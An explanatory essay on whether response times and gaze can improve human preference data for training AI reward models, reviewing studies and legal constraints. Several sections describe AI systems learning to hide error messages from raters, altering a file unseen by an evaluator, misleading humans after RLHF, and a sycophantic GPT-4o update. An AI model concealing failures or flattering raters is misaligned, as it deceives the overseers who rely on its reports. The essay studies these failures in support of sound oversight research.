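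Response speed can still help identify the correct answer where people who see a clear difference are usually right. In the experiments on generated faces and on memory for pairs of objects, slower answers were more often wrong, so giving them less weight would have helped. The same weighting would do harm on comparisons where a misleading feature makes the wrong option look obviously right. In the simple diffusion model, speed also can't separate a rater's right and wrong answers to the same comparison. With μ fixed, choice and response time are independent, so the rater's less common answer takes as long on average as the usual one.

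Slow raters may also be careful rather than indifferent. If a rater decides when the balance of evidence reaches +a or −a, the mean choice divided by the mean time gives μ/a, so someone who demands twice as much evidence seems to have a preference half as strong. A rater who stopped to look up when the canal opened would be slower still, and a method that treated the delay as indecision would give the best-informed vote the least weight. Echenique and colleagues assume in their main analysis that all raters share the same bounds, though they acknowledge caution may vary between people and over time.

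### What response time has improved

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the ratio of mean choice to mean response time to find a person's favourite option within a limited questioning time. They fitted a diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated how that participant would answer new questions. Adding response times consistently reduced how often their program picked the wrong option as the favourite. The benefit came mainly from strong preferences, as the table above suggests. For weak preferences, response times added little but did no harm.

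The ratio needs several responses to the same question, whereas preference datasets often contain just one. A program then has to estimate the mean time for each pair, and errors in that estimate distort the estimated preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reduced this problem by training the reward model to minimise the average of

(Y − (T − t) r₀ − r t)²

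Here Y is the choice, coded as +1 or −1, and T is the time it took. The program's estimate of the mean time is t, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the preference, and r is the improved estimate that the reward model is learning. If t is too low by 0.1, then T − t averages 0.1, and the formula subtracts about 0.1 × r₀ from the choice, which is almost exactly the adjustment needed to make r correct.

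This method produced more accurate reward models than using choices alone in all their experiments, including one with images from a large collection of real preference data. But the choices and response times in that experiment were simulated. An existing reward model, PickScore, scored the images in place of a human, and a diffusion process turned those scores into choices and times. The result shows that the method works on raters who follow the diffusion model, but not how well it would work on people.

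Three experiments tested predictions on real human responses, though not on ratings of AI outputs. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used choices that 100 people had made between a smaller sum of money now and ten dollars later. They trained a separate model for each person on 100 choices and tested it on about 40 other choices. Adding response times lowered the error rate from 7.5% to 6.3% and made almost 90% of the people appear more patient.

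On data from the same experiment, the later method for mixed groups estimated the participants' average preference more accurately than choices alone allowed, though both estimates were close. The score rose from about 0.993 to 0.998 on a scale where 1 means the estimate points in exactly the right direction.

Response times brought a larger improvement in predicting the choices of unfamiliar people. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained a small language model on choices between gambles, each offering an equal chance of one of two snacks. They then gave it examples from participants it had not seen in training. With 16 examples, adding response times raised its accuracy on these people's other choices from 63.1% to 70.5%. With only four, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 60.5%. In a simulation, response times improved accuracy for people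 who differed from those in the training data but slightly reduced it for people who were similar, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) sorts each rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. This way, it doesn't have to assume that a given response time means the same thing for everyone. With simulated raters, the method matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% of the data. The least encouraging result came from MultiPref, the data most like a developer's own, where response time performed poorly. In that dataset, 227 crowdworkers compared AI-written answers, with four judgements of each pair.

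Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers' other tasks may have obscured the connection between speed and preference. Besides choosing an answer, the crowdworkers had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities separately and give reasons. Reading time is probably another problem. The diffusion model separates the time people spend taking in the options from the time they spend deciding, and Sawarni and colleagues note that the time spent taking in the options may depend on the text. With two long answers on the screen, most of the recorded time may reflect how long and difficult they are.

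Agreement between the four crowdworkers worked better as a sign of preference strength, raising the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Using the crowdworkers' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But agreement has the same weakness as speed in the Suez example. If all four raters believed the false date, their agreement would train the reward model to score it even higher.

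### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the diffusion model, the source of a perceived difference doesn't matter. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when the difference comes from seeing only part of events. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error.

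Suppose that not trying is worth 0 to the rater and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. A failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the rater also dislikes the concealment. On seeing no mention of the program, the rater thinks the two possible explanations are equally likely. The rater's beliefs form a matrix with a row for each thing the log can show and a column for each thing that may have happened:

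| What the log shows | Never tried (worth 0) | Failed visibly (worth −5) | Failed and hid it (worth −6) | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the program | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −3 |
| An error | 0 | 1 | 0 | −5 |

Each perceived value is an average of the true values, weighted by the beliefs in its row. In the notation of Lang and colleagues, B is the belief matrix, G is the list of true values, and the product BG gives the perceived values. They assume that raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, but with perceived values in place of true ones. Leaving out a scaling constant, a rater who sees log o for one attempt and log o′ for another prefers the first with probability

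1 / (1 + e^−((BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)))

Standard training ignores the matrix and assumes the rater saw everything. It fits scores whose differences reproduce the raters' choice probabilities. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference, so with enough comparisons the reward model learns the perceived values, except for a constant added to all of them. Training the assistant on those scores then teaches it to make its work look as good as possible to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same events always produce the same log, and show that DPO has the same problem.

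In the example, a hidden failure looks two points better than a visible one, although it is a point worse, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. It would stop only if the rater believed that more than five in six silences meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this kind of hiding deceptive inflation. By their definition, an AI shows it if raters overestimate its results more, and see its behaviour as better, than they would with the best possible AI. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

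Raters who are too suspicious cause a different failure. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 and normally produces no message. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance that the installation worked, so the perceived value is 0.5. The assistant can prove that it succeeded by printing a detailed log, but the rater dislikes the clutter, which reduces the value to 4. Training favours the log because it scores 4 rather than 0.5, even though the quiet installation is worth more. Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for cases like this, in which an AI gives up real value to keep raters from underestimating its work.

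Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training produces a suboptimal AI that looks better than the best one, at least one of these failures must be present. The proof assumes a simplified rater with fixed beliefs and consistent values. They consider this assumption optimistic and expect problems with real raters to be at least as bad. They also note that in the unrealistic case where raters knew exactly how the AI tended to behave and reasoned perfectly about it, their mistakes would cancel out on average, and training would optimize for the right target.

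### What implicit signals can't repair

Lang and colleagues did not analyse response time or gaze, but their argument extends to any signal that depends on events only through what the rater sees and believes. An assistant that never tried and one that hid a failure leave identical logs. The rater forms the same belief in both cases, so response times, pupil sizes and eye movements should follow the same pattern too. If E is what happened, O is what the rater saw and S is the signal, then

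I(E; S | O) = 0

Recording more signals could help a developer estimate the perceived value, −3, more precisely, but the developer could never tell from them whether a particular silent log came from an assistant that did nothing (worth 0) or one that hid a failure (worth −6).

The same limit applies to a rater who firmly but wrongly believes that the canal opened in 1859. Nothing on the screen shows the correct year, so the rater would respond the same way if 1859 were right. With training on response times as well as choices, the reward model would learn the rater's mistaken preference from fewer comparisons.

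Another rater may half remember 1869 because they once read or heard the correct date. That memory is part of the rater's belief and is also connected to the truth. If the doubt slows the rater's answer or makes their eyes return to the date being judged, the signal could help a developer decide which approvals to check, but it would not provide the right year.

### Working back from feedback to values

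If a developer knew what the rater believed, the feedback could become useful again. In the first installation example, suppose the developer knows that the rater gives a silent log a perceived value of −3 and thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. Suppose other comparisons have already shown that not trying is worth 0. If V is the value of a hidden failure, then

−3 = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × V

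This gives V = −6. The developer can now penalise hidden failures directly if the training system has a record of what really happened. The rater's answers accurately reflected what the rater valued, but standard training applied them to the wrong events.

This wouldn't work if the developer didn't already know the value of not trying, because many pairs of values would fit the same feedback, including −3 for both. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, defined as all the changes to the true values that would leave every perceived value the same. Even unlimited feedback can't remove it, and in some cases it is large enough for an AI that hides errors to appear optimal.

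The researchers tested the correction on a simulated rater in four versions of the installation examples. Standard training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced it in three versions. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback was ambiguous according to their theory. They also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values when the feedback is unambiguous.

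Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe raters' beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball, because real raters don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. They recall an early experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew about the illusion could treat the approval as evidence that raters value grasping, and then reward real grasping.

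Applied to the Suez pair, the approach would work as follows. Suppose a rater gives 3 points for a correct date and 1 for good prose, and is sure that the canal opened in 1859:

| Answer | What the rater believes | Rater's score | What is true | Score if the rater knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct date, good prose | 4 | Wrong date, good prose | 1 |
| B | Wrong date, poor prose | 0 | Correct date, poor prose | 3 |

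Standard training would favour A by 4 points, although B is better by 2 according to the rater's own values. To discover this, the developer has to separate the value of the date from the value of the prose, but answer A's score of 4 is only their sum. A rater who cared only about prose and gave 4 points for it would produce the same scores, and would be right to prefer A.

Another answer could show how much each feature is worth. If the rater gives 3 points to a badly written answer whose date everyone agrees on, a correct date must be worth 3 points and good prose 1. Lang and Forré prove more generally that feedback is enough to recover the true values if the rater's beliefs about the examples shown, taken together, cover every combination of features that can really occur.

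The calculation needs the column that records what is true, which Lang and Forré initially assume the developer has. A model of the rater's beliefs can show that the rater cares about correct dates, but the developer needs another way to establish that 1859 is wrong. For this, Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain features that correspond to the ones people use. Such a model might represent the date as false even though the rater thinks it is true. The proposal is theoretical, and they did not test it on real raters.

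### Where gaze could help

Gaze may be more useful for modelling beliefs than for predicting answers, because it helps establish what the rater saw. The belief matrix has a row for each possible observation, and a developer needs to know which row applies. A real log may have thousands of lines, and if a rater reads only the last screen, the row for that screen applies, even though the whole log was available.

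Suppose a log contains an error message halfway down and a rater approves the work. The rater may consider the error unimportant or may never have seen it. If the rater's eyes never went near the message, the approval is not evidence that the error is acceptable. The developer could exclude that approval when estimating how much raters mind errors, or highlight the message and ask again. In the 1990 experiment, radiologists benefited from similar feedback that showed them where their gaze had lingered. A record of scrolling would provide some of the same information without an eye tracker, because a rater can't have read a line that never appeared on the screen.

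Evidence that someone looked at an error is harder to use. In the reading experiments, people often looked straight at the word that made a sentence absurd and still missed the problem. A rater might look at "1859" for a long time because they doubt the date, are memorising it, or were briefly distracted. To fill in the belief matrix, a developer would also need to know what the rater concluded, and asking about the date directly might be the easiest way to find out.

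### Models trained on approval

Experiments with language models have produced the kind of failure this theory predicts. Lang and Forré describe one in which a model altered a file without its simulated evaluator knowing, so the evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after RLHF. People had only a few minutes per item to judge the models' answers to questions about long passages and their solutions to programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. Those models are now old, but the result is still important because the tasks had known answers, which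 let the researchers measure approval separately from correctness.

The result fits deceptive inflation, since people overestimated the models' work by more after training. Limited time is probably part of the reason, because a program can look tidy and pass a quick check while failing on cases that nobody had time to try. But the experiment doesn't show what response times or gaze would have added. Giving faster judgements more weight would have made the problem worse if people accepted the wrong answers quickly and confidently, but might have reduced it if they hesitated more over those answers than over correct ones.

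In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users found that it flattered them and agreed too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

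OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But the episode does show that such a problem can be hard to notice from approval alone. Before the release, the company's trials suggested that users liked the new model, while some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

A program that predicted approval from response times or mouse movements could provide a similar reward signal for the many conversations that users never rate. These include conversations in which someone reads a flattering or false answer and leaves satisfied.

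## Collecting implicit signals from raters of AI outputs

Because gaze follows what raters believe, developers will be misled if they treat approval predicted from gaze as a measure of accuracy. This isn't a problem if they only want to know what users like.

### How belief-tracking affects each use

Predicting taste is the safest use of gaze data, because a rater's opinion of a poem is what the developer wants to know. Developers should still check whether gaze predicts those opinions better than response time, which is easier to record. With the polished Suez answer, though, developers can't tell from predicted approval whether a reader liked the prose or believed the date.

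Weighting factual labels by confidence helps only if confident raters are right more often. If raters make mistakes independently and an answer is right with probability p, the best weight for that answer in a vote is

ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose raters are right 80% of the time when they seem confident and 60% when they hesitate. The log-odds weights are 1.39 and 0.41, so a confident answer should count more than three times as much as a hesitant one. If raters share a misconception and their confident answers are right only 41% of the time, the weight is −0.36, and a confident answer is evidence for the opposite. A developer who estimates accuracy only from straightforward questions will miss such cases, so the test needs some misleading questions.

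A rater's beliefs hardly matter when gaze is used to catch carelessness, because someone whose eyes never reached answer B didn't compare it with answer A. Chang and colleagues measured how much of each worker's gaze fell on the answers and how many characters the worker viewed, and 39 of 83 workers fell below one of the study's thresholds. After also reading workers' summaries of their conversations, the researchers removed 24 people, so at least 15 who failed the gaze check stayed in. Gaze therefore seems better for choosing whose work to review than for deciding whom to exclude.

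Belief-tracking is the biggest problem when a developer wants to measure factual accuracy. Even a signal that adds some information about the truth may be too weak to correct any labels. In the earlier example, raters are right 66.4% of the time and look last at the rejected option in 35% of wrong answers and 18.4% of right ones. When a rater looks last at the rejected option, the chance that their answer is wrong rises to 49%. The answer is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so the developer wouldn't change any labels.

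Gaze could still help the developer decide which labels to check. In this example, about 24% of answers end with a look at the rejected option. If an infallible expert checked those, accuracy would rise to 78.2%, compared with 74.5% if the expert checked the same number of answers at random. The developer should find out whether checking the answers with the lowest stated confidence would raise accuracy as much.

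Detecting AI-made content is the least promising use of gaze data. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, treating long looks as a sign of a fake would have tended to flag real faces as fake. Developers who collect ratings of their own models' images already know which images are AI-made. Anyone trying to detect other people's AI images would need viewers who can tell the difference, and could ask those viewers directly instead of tracking their eyes.

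### Why a rater approved the false date

Gaze may be most useful for finding out why raters approve a false claim. A rater who picks the polished Suez answer may never have read "1859", may have read it in passing, or may have looked at it for a while and accepted it. Radiologists miss nodules in similar ways. The remedy depends on which of these happened:

| Gaze on the false date | Likely explanation | Remedy |
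|---|---|---|
| None | The rater skipped that part | Highlight the claim and ask again, or shorten the answer |
| About as long as on other numbers | The rater read the date without questioning it | Ask whether the date is right and allow time to look it up |
| Much longer than on other numbers | The rater believed the date, or had doubts but couldn't resolve them | Provide a source or ask an expert |

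The time a rater spends looking at the date should be compared with the time the same rater spends on other numbers, since a slow reader's passing glance can last as long as a fast reader's careful look. Asking the rater what year the answer gave and whether that year is correct would help check the explanation. A rater who looked at the date for a long time but can't recall it may have been distracted. One who knows the date is wrong but still prefers the answer hasn't made a factual mistake.

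On ordinary items, the developer doesn't know which claims are false, so this method can't classify each approval. The developer can still learn what the project needs by planting errors. If raters approve most of the planted errors without reading them, shorter answers might fix the problem for less money than hiring experts.

### Designing the collection

A project that tests gaze properly could proceed as follows:

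1. Ask which answer the rater prefers. On a random selection of items, ask afterwards whether either answer contains a factual error. Raters who expect that question every time may start hunting for errors, which would change how they read.
2. Include items with known answers. Half the raters could see the polished Suez answer with 1859 and half with 1869, and the same for the clumsy answer. Both dates have four digits, so a difference in gaze can't come from the length or layout of the text, though it could come from how familiar each date is.
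3. Randomise which side each answer appears on and whether a planted error comes early or late. Chang and colleagues found that people concentrated on the early part of an answer and read the left answer faster than the right one.
4. Calibrate the tracker, then check it every few minutes by asking the rater to look at some dots. Save the error for each rater instead of relying on the manufacturer's average.
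5. Record the choice first, then ask how likely the rater thinks it is to be right, from 50% to 100%. For taste, ask how strong the preference is. Log response time and scrolling too.
6. Predict the truth from the choice, stated confidence and response time. Then add gaze, leaving out the last fixation and the final second, and see whether the predictions improve. Put the last fixation back only in a separate analysis.
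7. Test the predictions on new raters and new items. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested theirs on new people, but those people judged image pairs from the same pool.
8. Report how often the signal predicts the rater's choice and how often it predicts the truth as separate figures. Also report how much it adds about the truth once the choice and confidence are known.

The number of planted errors needed depends on the size of the effect. For an effect as large as the one in the earlier example, the project needs about 130 wrong answers, which takes roughly 390 ratings of items with known answers. If one item in five has a known answer, that means about 1,900 ratings in total, and more if mistakes cluster on particular people or questions.

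The developer should also compare gaze tracking with other uses of the same money. If tracking makes each rating 50% more expensive, two tracked ratings cost as much as three ordinary ones. If raters are right 66.4% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of three is right 73.7% of the time and a majority of five 78.6%. But if they are right only 41% of the time, adding raters lowers accuracy, to 36.6% for a majority of three, and the money would be better spent on experts or on time to check sources.

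### What a webcam can measure

Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested a webcam tracker called Chiasm on 505 people using their own computers. They also tested 101 other people with WebGazer, the open-source tracker that Chang and colleagues used. Belopolsky and Perdreau co-founded the company that makes Chiasm, so an independent comparison would be welcome. The table converts the errors into lines of text, assuming 0.6 centimetres per line and, for laboratory trackers, a viewing distance of 60 centimetres:

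| Tracker | Average error | Lines of text |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tracker under ideal conditions | 0.5 cm | 1 |
| Laboratory tracker in the AI image study | 0.8 cm | 1.3 |
| Chiasm, just after calibration | 2.4 cm | 4 |
| Chiasm, after a game that encouraged head movement | 3.8 cm | 6 |
| WebGazer, just after calibration | 4.5 cm | 8 |
| WebGazer, after the game | 6.2 cm | 10 |

Part of the increase in error may come from the participants rather than the tracker. Chiasm's error had already risen to 3.2 centimetres before the game, when motionless dots replaced pulsating ones. The researchers suspect that these held people's attention less well.

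A webcam can therefore often show which of two well-separated answers someone is reading, but not whether they read a single detail such as "1859". Developers could put each claim in its own large box, or have raters click to reveal one passage at a time. Clicking interrupts normal reading, but it records which passages the rater opened and doesn't need a camera. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (Lau and Kasneci, 2026) lists similar methods as alternatives when webcam tracking is unavailable or raises privacy concerns.

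Lau and Kasneci reviewed 40 studies and found that webcams reproduce many laboratory results, but with effects 40–60% as large. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the data needed to detect it, so finding a three-point difference in last looks with webcams would take about 19,000 comparisons instead of 4,800.

Webcam data also lagged by 200 to 700 milliseconds in some of these studies. With a 300-millisecond lag, the position recorded at the key press is where the rater was looking 300 milliseconds earlier. Some raters will have moved their eyes to the chosen option since then, so a webcam may record the wrong last fixation even if it can easily distinguish the two sides.

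Long recordings cause further problems. In Lau and Kasneci's own data from 205 people in simulated job interviews with an AI, longer recordings tended to have lower quality grades, and the estimated chance of a low grade reached 50% at 137 seconds. The commercial platform that recorded the data based its grades on factors such as gaps in the recording, not on how accurately it located people's gaze. Even so, someone comparing two long chatbot answers could easily take more than 137 seconds. Recalibrating more often might help, but it can annoy participants, one of whom complained that reminders about head position covered the interviewer or the exit button.

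Excluding people with poor recordings can also change whose opinions the project collects. Chiasm's average error after the game was 5.0 centimetres for people with glasses and 3.7 for those without. A strict accuracy threshold would exclude more people with glasses, so a developer should check whether the excluded raters made different choices. Chang and colleagues found that reading habits also vary, with some people reading steadily to the end, some going back over what they had read, and some barely reading the answer. A short look may therefore mean different things for different people.

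### Raters who know they are being recorded

Raters who know a camera is following their eyes may read more carefully, or may rush to avoid looking indecisive. Keeping still for the tracker could also distract them. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Papadopoulos and colleagues had a comparison group that did the same task without eye tracking, so their experiments can't show how much the tracking changed people's judgements.

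To measure this, the developer would need to recruit people willing to have their gaze recorded, randomly assign half of them to do the task with the camera off, and tell everyone whether their camera is on. Comparing volunteers with people who refused would be less informative, because the two groups might judge differently anyway. Detecting a five-point change from 66.4% accuracy would take about 1,400 answers per group, before allowing for repeated answers from the same people. The comparison should also include confidence, response time and preferences, which could change even if accuracy didn't.

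Paying raters according to their gaze would also give them a reason to fake it. If a long look earns a bonus, raters can stare at an answer without reading it. Telling them that their gaze won't affect their pay would reduce that incentive, provided it's true.

### The law on recording raters' gaze

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers gaze records that a company can link to a person, for instance through a worker's account. The company needs a legal basis for collecting them and must explain what it collects and why. If it relies on consent, raters must be free to refuse, so it should offer equally paid work without a camera. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, but this normally doesn't apply to gaze recorded only to study reading. Changes to the GDPR are under negotiation, but White reports in *EU member states finalize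 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments want to keep its definition of personal data.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the ban to contractors and virtual workplaces, which would include most paid online raters. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, and the guidelines include eye tracking and typing patterns, so mouse movements probably count too. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

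The guidelines don't specify whether confidence is an emotion. They allow a university to track students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, because this doesn't involve inferring emotions, which suggests that a developer may record whether a rater's eyes reached a claim. But they prohibit using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, or employees' boredom, and they use a broad reading of "emotion". A regulator could treat hesitation the same way. A developer could reply that being 70% sure of a date is a judgement about the date, not a feeling, but this argument might not succeed.

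Predicting paid raters' approval from their gaze may be even riskier legally, because the AI Act's preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion. Predicting taste is the scientifically safest use of gaze, but it may be one of the hardest to defend legally. Calling the project AI safety research wouldn't help, because the European Commission limits the safety exception to protecting life and health.

The workplace ban doesn't cover ordinary chatbot users, but a system that infers their emotions from gaze would still count as high-risk. The rules for such systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

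Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, may be a bigger obstacle for companies that hire raters through online marketplaces. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive prohibits digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring to process or infer a worker's "emotional or psychological state", even if the worker is self-employed. Confidence fits that description more easily than it fits "emotion". The prohibition isn't limited to biometric data, so it could cover confidence inferred from response times. It is less clear how it applies to confidence that workers state themselves as part of the task.

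The directive also bars a platform from collecting data while someone isn't working or offering to work, so the camera has to be off during breaks. The platform must tell workers in writing what it monitors and ask for their views when it assesses the privacy risks. If gaze data suggests that a rater is careless, a human has to make any decision to suspend the account.

The United States has no general federal law on biometric privacy, and state laws differ. The best known is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face geometry. It doesn't mention gaze position, but a webcam tracker may map the face to find the eyes. That map might count as a scan of face geometry only if it can identify someone, a condition that a federal appeals court adopted in 2024. If the law applies, the company must state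 in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and get a written release before it starts. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Processing the video on the rater's own computer and saving only gaze positions would reduce the privacy risk, but it may not remove the need for a release.
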